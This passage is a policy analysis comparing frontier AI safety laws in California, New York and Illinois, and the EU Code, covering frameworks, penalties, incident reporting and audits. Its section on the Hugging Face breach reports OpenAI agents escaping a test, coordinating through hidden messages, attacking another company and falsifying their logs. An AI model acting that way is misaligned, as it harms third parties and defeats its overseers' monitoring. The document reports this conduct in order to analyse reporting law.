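New York and Illinois set higher penalties for repeat violations. The tracking service BillTrack50 lists New York's maximums as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has the same maximums, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. The version of the bill that the Illinois Senate passed, available on the state General Assembly's website, explicitly lists failure to follow one's own framework as a violation.

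| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Description of each subject | How the company "approaches" it | How the company handles it, "in detail" | As in California |
| Separate disclosure statement | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

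These penalties are small for the companies concerned. A developer with revenue just above $500 million would pay at most about 0.2 percent of it for a first violation, compared with the AI Act's usual maximum of 3 percent. But a European fine would require a breach of the Act's own duties, and a company that broke its own framework would not necessarily have breached them.

The frameworks also go to different readers. European signatories give theirs to the EU's AI Office, while American developers post theirs on their own websites. California and Illinois let a company redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe the kind of material it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. Neither state requires it to send the unredacted framework to an agency, although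 in Illinois the company's outside auditor can see it.

Both states require developers to submit confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and to review their frameworks every year. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It is unclear which version binds the developer in the meantime.

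### One document for several regulators

One document can cover the ten subjects for all three states. A company that writes enough detail for New York will also satisfy California and Illinois, and it can post the framework once on its own website. A second or third state would therefore add almost nothing to the cost of the framework itself, less than the 10 per filing in the earlier hypothetical example. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized", which is accurate for this duty.

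The same is true of the report that developers must publish with each new model. All three states accept a system card if it contains the required information, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* confirms for New York. Illinois also wants large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, but companies can use that format everywhere, so the reports can stay compatible.

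A company that follows a common framework must still file separate paperwork in New York and Illinois. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, for which it must also pay a share of the costs. Illinois has a similar rule and requires the names of major owners and three contact people.

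Europe is a harder test because the Code also covers harmful manipulation. When METR compared twelve companies' public policies in December 2025, only Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's listed manipulation as a risk they covered, and of those two, only Google DeepMind's had capability thresholds. The other companies would need to add to their public policies or give the AI Office additional material. Some of them may not have a model that the Code covers, and METR's comparison doesn't include documents that companies send to regulators privately.

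Writing a European framework is therefore likely to save a company much of the work of writing a Californian one, but the reverse saves less. A company with a Californian framework might already have described its security and internal governance, but for the European one it would still have to make its risk tiers measurable, forecast when its models would reach them and study manipulation.

Governments could reduce this extra work by recognising one another's rules. Illinois already does this for federal law by letting a developer comply with the Illinois act by meeting an equivalent federal standard, provided the standard also requires outside audits. California allows this only for incident reports. Another Illinois bill would go further, with a provision that SB 315 doesn't include. A developer that had already written a substantially similar safety protocol could meet the bill's safety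 protocol requirement by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice. This would be a legal version of the converter in the coordination game.

Even without mutual recognition, a state could change its list with little loss of compatibility. Suppose Illinois replaced its ten subjects with ten new ones. A company could add ten chapters to its existing framework, and California would still accept the longer document because its law doesn't limit what else a framework may contain. The new chapters might be expensive to write, but they would cost the same if Illinois were the only state with a law. A direct conflict would be more serious, such as one state requiring a company to publish something that another prohibited, but California already lets companies redact material to comply with any state or federal law.

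This suggests that the framework duty provides a small compatibility benefit, and that most changes a state might want would preserve it.

### What companies have promised

The twelve policies in METR's comparison have similar outlines. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, and nine set capability thresholds. Only seven state the company will try to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it, which matters because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

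METR recorded whether each element was present, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how much each framework committed its company to do. They scored twelve frameworks published after the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a supporting quotation and their reasoning for each score so that others could check their judgement.

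Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The study also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve companies for each criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score with every company's best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and deciding what is acceptable | 17% | 39% |
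| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The widest gap is in governance. METR found some accountability provisions in all twelve policies, yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Most also scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified. None reached 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, because companies tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how they would measure them.

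These scores need some caution because they involve subjective judgement and measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. The benchmark is also demanding, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. But the field's youth can't explain the whole shortfall, because the combined score is three times the median and every practice in it comes from an AI company.

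The study predates California's framework duty, which began in January 2026, so it can't show whether the law has improved the frameworks. It does show that many companies had promised little before a law required them to keep their promises.

### Companies can rewrite their own rules

The wording of a promise matters more once breaking it can lead to a fine. One company might write that it will stop training a model if the model's cyber abilities pass a threshold before safeguards are ready, while another writes that it "may consider" stopping. If both continue training in that situation, only the first has broken its framework. Stelling and colleagues found such discretionary language in most frameworks, including for decisions as important as pausing development. The state laws give companies a reason to keep this language, though a fairly weak one because the penalties are so small.

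A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). METR counted Anthropic among eight companies with conditions for halting development, but used the earlier version of the company's policy.

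SB 53 had been in force for almost two months by then, and it allows a change like this if the company publishes the new text and its reasons for the change. If the company keeps a voluntary policy separate from the framework the law requires, it might not have to publish either when it changes that policy.

Anthropic's new condition also makes its conduct depend partly on what its rivals do. Stelling and colleagues had already seen several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could lead them all to lower their standards. If each company's framework lets it continue without adequate safeguards because the others might, every company can follow its framework without having to pause.

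There is a reasonable case for letting companies revise their promises, since a law that fixed today's testing methods could leave them running obsolete tests for years. A company may also behave better than its written promises require. Two months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release, although the pledge had been about development, not deployment. Flexible rules also give governments less reason to leave the shared design, since companies can adopt better practices without a new law.

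The less favourable reading is that the laws are easy to keep because they require so little. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that a developer may satisfy the letter of a statute by vouching for itself, while outsiders cannot verify the claims that matter most, such as the absence of hidden objectives in a model. They go too far in suggesting that California gave up civil penalties when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53, but a penalty for breaking a framework doesn't help if the developer has made no firm commitments in it.

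The evidence suggests that the laws don't bind a company to a commitment to halt development, because the company can remove that commitment from its framework when it becomes inconvenient. The laws do bind companies to publication and honesty, since editing a framework doesn't remove either duty.

A state that wanted a firmer commitment could require every framework to include a condition for halting development, and the other states would still accept those frameworks. Companies would probably fight such a bill because they wouldn't want to be bound by the condition, and they would have the same reason even if no other state had a frontier AI law.

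## Incident reporting duties and the gap they share

Incident reports from different states should be easier to compare than the frameworks, because California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that this shared definition leaves out a lot.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53, as published by the California Legislature, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

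1. **Weights:** someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
2. **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

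The threshold for a catastrophic risk is the same as in the framework duty: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) and the act published by the Illinois General Assembly contain the same four triggers. Illinois's final text sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, as New York's does, while California allows 15 days.

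| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
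| First yearly public summary | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 | None required of the AI Office by the Code |

The European deadlines depend on severity, as CSIS notes. The Code gives a provider two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It allows fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights.

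In the states, the 24-hour warning goes to the police or another suitable public safety agency. It doesn't replace the usual report. A developer that has alerted the police must still tell New York's new office within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

All frontier developers must file these reports, including those with less than $500 million in revenue. But SB 53's penalty for failing to report applies only to large frontier developers, and Pozza and colleagues describe New York's penalties the same way. A smaller company could apparently fail to report an incident without risking a fine under either provision.

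All three states exempt the reports from public records laws and publish only anonymised summaries. California and Illinois let officials pass reports to their own legislature, governor and state agencies and to the federal government, but their laws don't mention other states. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) allows transfers to "other governmental entities", which could include California's emergency office. The sharing rules therefore only partly provide for the states to combine their data, though the definitions would allow it.

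### A theft of model weights

Suppose a large developer discovers on the morning of Monday 1 March 2027 that hackers have copied the weights of its best model. All three state laws will be in force by then. On 20 March, the hackers use the model in an attack that injures someone, and the developer learns of it the same day.

| Text | Report due after the theft | Report due after the injury |
|---|---|---|
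| EU Code | 6 March | Updates to the earlier report |
| New York | None | 23 March |
| Illinois | None | 23 March |
| California | None | 4 April |

Only the European Code requires a report before anyone is hurt, because its five-day category includes the theft of model weights. The American duties begin nearly three weeks later, when the theft results in an injury. If the developer discovered the theft and the injury at the same time, the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would come first.

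The 24-hour rule doesn't cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. It applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a theft isn't a critical safety incident until it has caused an injury. The developer could know that the thieves were about to use the model in an attack and still have no duty under this rule to warn the police. It might well warn them anyway, or another law might require it to.

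The result could be different if the model copied out its own weights. That might count as evading control, which SB 53 lists as one of the routes to catastrophe. The law's definition of property also includes intangible property, so a developer could in theory count weights worth over $1 billion as a catastrophic loss. But the developer would probably still have its own copy, and a court might not accept that it had lost the property.

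California's 15-day deadline is little help to a company subject to all these rules, because the company must prepare a report for the other two states within 72 hours anyway. All three states ask for much the same facts: the date, why the incident qualifies and a short description. If California shortened its deadline to 72 hours, the company would only have to send it the same report by then, while an extension to 30 days would save the company almost no work. The compatibility benefit of a shared deadline is therefore close to zero.

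### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, summarises what OpenAI and METR found. The agents had got onto the internet through a software flaw and left one another hidden messages on a message board. About 1,200 agents found the board and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to gain an advantage in the test. They also falsified parts of their own activity logs.

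OpenAI itself disclosed the breach. Politico reported that the breach fell outside existing disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

Under SB 53's definitions, the breach fairly clearly falls outside three of the four reporting triggers. Agents that escape a test and attack another company are out of control in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 requires the loss of control to cause death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that this one did. The trigger for stolen model weights also requires death or bodily injury, so the breach would not have qualified even if the agents had stolen a frontier model's weights. The definition of catastrophic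 risk covers cyberattacks without human oversight, but nothing suggests damage near its $1 billion threshold.

The deception trigger is harder to rule out because it doesn't require an injury. Falsifying logs looks like an attempt to subvert the developer's monitoring. The law exempts deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was designed to elicit it. That exception is narrower than Mission Local's description of the reporting duty as covering incidents outside an evaluation. A test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to make agents falsify their logs.

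The remaining condition is that the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, and SB 53 doesn't specify how large an increase is material. Hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack and concealing what they did could be evidence of such an increase. OpenAI could answer that breaking into a software platform is far less serious than killing 50 people.

Snow spoke before METR published its findings in late August, so he may not have known about the falsified logs. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the deception trigger didn't apply. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the breach.

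### The same gap in three states

New York and Illinois would reach the same result if they read their definitions as California does. Neither state's reporting duty was in force in July, and their shorter deadlines would not have applied to an event that did not qualify. New York's "reasonable belief" standard lets a developer report before it is certain that an incident happened, but the suspected event must still fit one of the four triggers.

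The answer would probably have been different under the European Code, because its five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks and doesn't require death or injury. But the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment, and it is unclear how far the reporting duty covers a model still being tested internally. European reports are also confidential, so the public can't check whether OpenAI sent one.

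New York had a wider definition before it copied California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that passed that June, covered four kinds of event besides critical harm itself:

- a model acting autonomously without a user's request
- the theft or escape of model weights, or unauthorised access to them
- the critical failure of technical or administrative controls
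- unauthorised use of a model

An event of this kind had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, but the harm did not have to happen. Large developers would have had 72 hours to report the event to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division.

The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified, since the agents acted on their own and escaped containment controls. The hypothetical theft of weights would have been reportable by 4 March if it showed the required increase in risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both Californian bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would also have covered the Hugging Face breach.

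Critics had pointed out the difference before New York gave up its wording. In the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which studies existential risk, called the theft of weights a "huge red flag". She said New York's bill dealt with the problem and California's fell short. When the governor signed the act, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presented the 72-hour deadline as an improvement on California's law. New York kept the faster deadline but applied it to far fewer events.

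Similar wording therefore produced the same gap in three states. Romano found this kind of shared error, on a much larger scale, in international bank rules. Illinois couldn't have learned from the breach, which OpenAI disclosed in July. The legislature had already sent the bill to the governor on 26 June, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. New York had a better text available but chose to align with California.

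One argument for a narrow definition is that agencies could receive more minor reports than they could read if developers had to report every unauthorised use of a model. But a state could add the theft of weights, or a break-in at another company, without making the definition nearly that broad. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a wider definition, which also includes unauthorised access to weights that causes property damage. The legislature used this definition only to identify which employees have special protection.

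One state could also adopt a wider trigger without conflicting with the narrower ones elsewhere, because a developer would just file an extra report in that state. New York may not need a new act to do this, since its office can write rules that add reporting requirements. The gap spread because legislators copied one another, but that doesn't make it hard for any of them to close.

### OpenAI's request to California

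On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's 21 August request to strengthen SB 53 was narrower. The wording quoted by Willing would have developers monitor their models but doesn't mention disclosure.

Monitoring is useful, but the quoted proposal doesn't change the four reporting triggers. A developer could detect an attack like the one on Hugging Face and still conclude it had nothing to report. To prevent this, legislators would also have to add such attacks to the definition of a critical safety incident. The proposal's wording is about attacks on third parties, so it wouldn't cover hackers stealing the developer's own weights.

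The request came in the final days of the legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, welcomed it because policymakers often overlook the danger a model can pose before release. SB 53 already partly accounts for that danger, since its reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved a company's internal use of a model.

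Because OpenAI had no duty to report the breach, it decided how much outsiders could investigate. Mission Local reports that the AI research groups METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. A compulsory report would have reached officials on a fixed schedule, but its short description of the breach would have revealed much less than even this limited inquiry did.

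### When a federal report counts

In 2025, OpenAI wanted a broader way to avoid duplicate rules. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes OpenAI's Chris Lehane as arguing that companies following looser federal or international guidelines should not have to follow California's. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, doubted that the company cared much about harmonization and suspected it wanted fewer bills.

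The states adopted a stricter version of the idea. Each has a substitution clause, which lets a developer meet the state's reporting duty by meeting a federal one. The state must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, its own. Once a developer declares that it will use this route, breaking the federal standard violates state law.

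New York's clause requires that the state receive copies of the federal reports at the same time as the federal government. California's doesn't, so the state's emergency office might hear about an incident only if federal officials passed the information on.

None of the clauses allows a report to the EU or another state as a substitute. They also have little effect until there is a suitable federal standard. Lehane expects a national law early in 2027, according to The Next Web, but a designated guidance document could be enough for incident reporting in California and New York. Unlike Illinois, those states don't require the federal standard to include audits.

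Once a federal standard existed, the clauses would change how much it costs developers when a state departs from the shared rule. Suppose each report costs a developer 10 and a single federal report satisfies all three states, so the developer pays 10 in total. If New York then made the theft of weights reportable and the federal standard didn't, the state and federal standards might no longer be substantially equivalent. In that case, New York's office would have to withdraw the designation, and the developer would pay 20 because it would also need a separate New York report.

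If New York instead narrowed its definition, the federal standard would be stricter than the state's and would still qualify, so the developer would continue to pay 10. The clauses therefore make it slightly more expensive for a state to add to the shared rule, while a state that loosens its rule keeps the full benefit of the single report.

The effect is small, because one more short report is a minor burden for a company that trains frontier models. A state could also avoid most of this effect by putting the new duty in a separate provision and leaving the old one eligible for substitution. New York's developers would then file an extra report only when someone stole a model's weights.

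## What happened when US states tried to depart

In theory, a state could add a stricter duty to the shared design without losing much compatibility. Legislatures in three states have passed bills that went further than the shared design, but only the Illinois bill became law with its most demanding duty intact. California's legislature passed SB 1047 before any state had the shared design, and New York's passed the RAISE Act about three months before California enacted SB 53. Illinois started from the shared design in 2026 and added an audit.

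### California's first attempt

SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols, as later laws do, but before training a covered model they would also have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. The bill would also have placed duties on the companies that supply computing power and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

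Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

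He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, as long as it was based on evidence. He did not object that California would be out of step with other governments.

Newsom's stated objections can't fully explain his veto of SB 1047, because SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, also selects models by computing power, regardless of how people use them. The bills differ more in what they require of companies. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no shutdown duty, no duties for suppliers of computing power and no new board. By the time he signed SB 53, Newsom had also received the expert report he had asked for, so he may have felt better informed. But he seems to have cared more about the weight of the duties than about the computing threshold.

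### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to Governor Newsom while California's legislature was considering SB 53. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a parallel framework such as the EU Code of Practice, or had a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the Code. It had also committed to working with CAISI, the federal testing centre, so it could expect to qualify by either route.

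Lehane argued that California would otherwise duplicate work that larger governments were already doing. He said national bodies could run tests that a state couldn't, because some need sensitive information and national security expertise. Chinese companies, he added, would probably ignore state laws and would gain if their American rivals had to follow inconsistent ones. In its public post about the letter, OpenAI compared the danger to the effects of California's 1970 environmental review law, which it blamed for making housing much harder to build.

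Critics answered that a developer could sign a code without complying with it. Under OpenAI's proposal, California would still have counted a developer as compliant if it signed the European Code and then skipped a test promised in its framework. Any enforcement would have been up to the EU, whereas under SB 53 California's attorney general can seek a penalty. The federal route was weaker still, because the agreements with CAISI were voluntary and CAISI couldn't force a company to act on a bad test result. Critics also pointed out that the Code requires companies to publish less than SB 53 does.

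A narrower, more reasonable version of the proposal would have let California accept documents written for the EU but still punish developers for breaking their promises. This would have removed duplicate work without handing enforcement to another government. The final SB 53 let federal standards substitute for its own only in incident reporting, and it did not let the European Code substitute for any of them.

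In August 2025, when no American state had a frontier AI law, OpenAI appealed to harmonization against the bill that would become the first one. A few months later, it pressed New York to match that law. A company that simply wants one set of rules could sincerely take both positions, but in both cases the aligned option would have required less of OpenAI than the legislature's bill.

### New York's bill and the governor's rewrite

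Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act in New York. Bores gave the leading AI companies a draft about a year before the governor's decision and a second one in December 2024, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Some companies responded in detail. The legislature then narrowed the bill, before California had a law to copy, and passed it in June 2025. In the texts published by the New York State Senate, one kind of critical harm first involved a model acting with "limited human intervention", but the June version required "no meaningful human intervention".

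The June bill's most demanding clause would have barred a developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Suppose a company's own tests showed that a new model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, and the company had no effective safeguard. Under SB 53, it would have to publish a summary of the results and follow its own framework, which might allow the release. The June bill would have prohibited the release even if the framework allowed it.

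Governor Hochul then used an unusual New York procedure that lets a governor sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. In December 2025 she sent the sponsors a marked-up draft that struck out the whole bill and replaced it with SB 53 almost word for word. Issie Lapowsky first reported this in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, citing two people who had read the draft.

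Two law firms summarized the June bill. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes who was covered, and Willkie (2025) describes the provisions on incidents and penalties. David Dayen, executive editor of the magazine The American Prospect, gives further details of the redline. The final text is the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which Hochul signed in March 2026.

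| | June 2025 bill | December 2025 redline | Text signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for training | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | As in the redline |
| Models distilled from larger ones | Specific rules | No specific rules | No specific rules |
| Release of unreasonably risky models | Prohibited | No prohibition | No prohibition |
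| Safety document | Must describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Describes the company's approach | Describes "in detail" how the company handles each subject |
| Events to report | Critical harm, or events showing an increased risk of it | California's definition | California's definition |
| Usual deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

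Besides the release ban, New York lost its spending test and its rules on distillation. The spending test would have covered developers with little revenue, such as Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence, which Transformer says is thought to be training models on a large scale. The distillation rules were aimed at companies such as China's DeepSeek. "They just let China off the hook," one of Lapowsky's sources said. The change also delayed the law. The June text would have taken effect 90 days after Hochul signed it in December, but its replacement starts on 1 January 2027.

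The new reporting duty's deception trigger doesn't require any harm, so Lapowsky and the San Francisco Public Press (2026) both go slightly too far when they describe the duty as applying only after harm has occurred.

### What New York won back

Legislators won back some provisions in about ten days of negotiation, even though one of Lapowsky's sources had described the governor's message as "Take it or leave it". According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), they restored the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report an incident that a developer reasonably believes has happened. They also replaced "approaches" with "handles" and required detail, as the June bill had for many parts of the safety document.

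The final law also goes further than California's by creating an oversight office, requiring disclosure statements and setting higher penalties for repeat violations. The office can fine large developers $1,000 for each day they fail to file a statement. But Morrison Foerster notes that New York has no equivalent of SB 53's whistleblower protections.

Bores told City & State that the deal proved California's SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The final law does go further than SB 53 on deadlines, oversight and penalties for repeat violations, but not on whether a company may release a dangerous model.

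### Why Hochul chose California's text

In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", a reason unrelated to other states. The June bill did rely on vague words. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable". But Hochul could have asked for a definition. Her redline also cut the penalties by at least 90 percent and exempted developers without much revenue, and neither change made the law more specific.

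Industry groups had been fighting the bill for months. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, two technology trade groups, asked Hochul to veto it. The Chamber of Progress complained in its letter that the bill lacked a clear policy rationale, a concrete public benefit and any demonstrated urgency. The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements against RAISE and other New York bills. In some of the advertisements, the network warned that overregulation could wipe out thousands of technology jobs.

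The campaign also targeted Bores, who was running for Congress. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), released its first attack ad against him in the week of the redline. The PAC's funders included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its leaders described RAISE as part of a "patchwork" of state laws that would slow American progress and help China.

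One of Lapowsky's sources said of Hochul, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affect government decisions. The donations alone explain little, because they came from both sides. Bores co-hosted an event that raised nearly $250,000 for Hochul's re-election, while Dayen reports fundraisers by the trade group Tech:NYC and by Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill and backed the super PAC.

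The order of events is better evidence. Opponents were already advertising against RAISE in June 2025, when SB 53 was still only a bill, and some trade groups wanted a veto rather than a closer match to SB 53. But AI companies and start-ups urged Hochul to mirror SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. Once California had passed its law, opponents who were already campaigning could make the more respectable request that New York match it, and Hochul had a finished text that another Democratic governor had signed.

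SB 53 may also have kept New York from ending up with no law. Transformer reported in October 2025 that insiders considered a veto of New York's bill unlikely, especially now that California had acted. Having another state's law as a benchmark can make a moderate law easier to pass and a strict one harder.

Some evidence suggests that Hochul wanted to match California for its own sake. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that her office insisted on California's approach and that he and his colleagues couldn't persuade it otherwise. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of RAISE's wording to SB 53's, yet the redline used California's. If so, Hochul went further towards uniformity than the local lobby had asked. Dayen, however, reports that a Tech:NYC representative wanted a bill closer to California's. Both reports could be true, since the group may have wanted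 a similar text but not an identical one. Hochul may also have liked California's text because it was politically safe, not because it would save companies work.

The provisions Hochul refused to restore are more revealing. A ban on dangerous releases doesn't conflict with California's framework duty. A company could have obeyed the ban and still published the same framework in both states, so the ban was a compatible addition in the coordination game. A higher maximum penalty requires no extra documents either. If Hochul's main aim had been to spare companies duplicate work, she could have kept the ban and the penalties and insisted on a common deadline and reporting form. Instead she gave up the common deadline, agreed to a new disclosure statement and refused to restore the ban. This left companies free to make their own release decisions, a freedom they would have wanted even if New York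 had been the only state with a law.

New York also gained little from matching California. Lapowsky points out that large developers already had the same duties under SB 53, so the copied parts of New York's law mostly added a second attorney general who could enforce them. One of her sources saw little difference between signing the redline and vetoing the bill.

Other states' rules also did not stop the legislature from keeping its own text. If lawmakers had not passed the amendment in early 2026, the June version would have taken effect. They would have broken a deal with a governor whose signature they needed on other bills, a powerful deterrent that came entirely from within the state. Gounardes called the deal a pragmatic compromise and said that he and his colleagues would try to fix it later.

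New York also faced federal pressure, since President Trump was preparing an executive order against state AI laws in the same week as the redline. It seems most likely that New York was moved by pressure from the industry, which used alignment as its argument. SB 53 made that argument easier to accept. Accounts of the negotiations rely heavily on anonymous sources and the bill's sponsors, so Hochul's own motives remain uncertain.

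### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois lawmakers started from New York's final text. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes SB 315 as "modeled after similar laws in California and New York." The law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, imposes a duty that neither of those states does.

The version that the Illinois Senate passed, published by the Illinois General Assembly, requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted framework, though the developer can require the auditor to read it on the premises and take no notes.

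The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied with its framework and publication duties, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

The law firm Akerman describes Illinois's audit requirement as a way to verify compliance, for which neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism. Suppose a company promises to test each new model for cyber capabilities before release, then fails to test one. In California, the attorney general would have to find out from a whistleblower, an investigation or the company's own documents. In Illinois, an auditor with access to the records should notice within about a year.

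Illinois could require the audit without other states acting at the same time, as with the compatible addition in the coordination game. If California later wanted an audit, it could accept the Illinois auditor's report.

Illinois's audit also had the support of two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. They did not join the technology lobby's fierce campaign against the bill, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). In New York, industry groups campaigned against the bill containing the release ban. Both the audit and the ban were compatible with California's law. This suggests that a state's ability to add duties depends more on which companies object than on how closely the rules match. The comparison is imperfect, because an audit is a much milder duty than a ban and can't stop a release.

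Illinois legislators chose the common template even though they had other designs in front of them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill from SB 315, would protect developers from liability for disasters they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A company could therefore use these documents to avoid paying for deaths on a large scale. The bill would also accept compliance with another state's substantially similar framework, which SB 315 does not. Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a House bill, combined audits of frontier developers with child protection plans for large chatbot providers.

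SB 315 also prevents departures within Illinois. It reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago can't write its own rules.

### Audits in other states

In 2025, late amendments to California's SB 53 removed a requirement for third-party audits, cut fines and relaxed reporting duties after technology lobbyists objected, according to the San Francisco Public Press. No other state had a frontier AI law at the time, so California can't have dropped the audits to match another state's law. Newsom has since approved SB 813, which creates a process for designating independent assessors, but California still doesn't require developers to use them.

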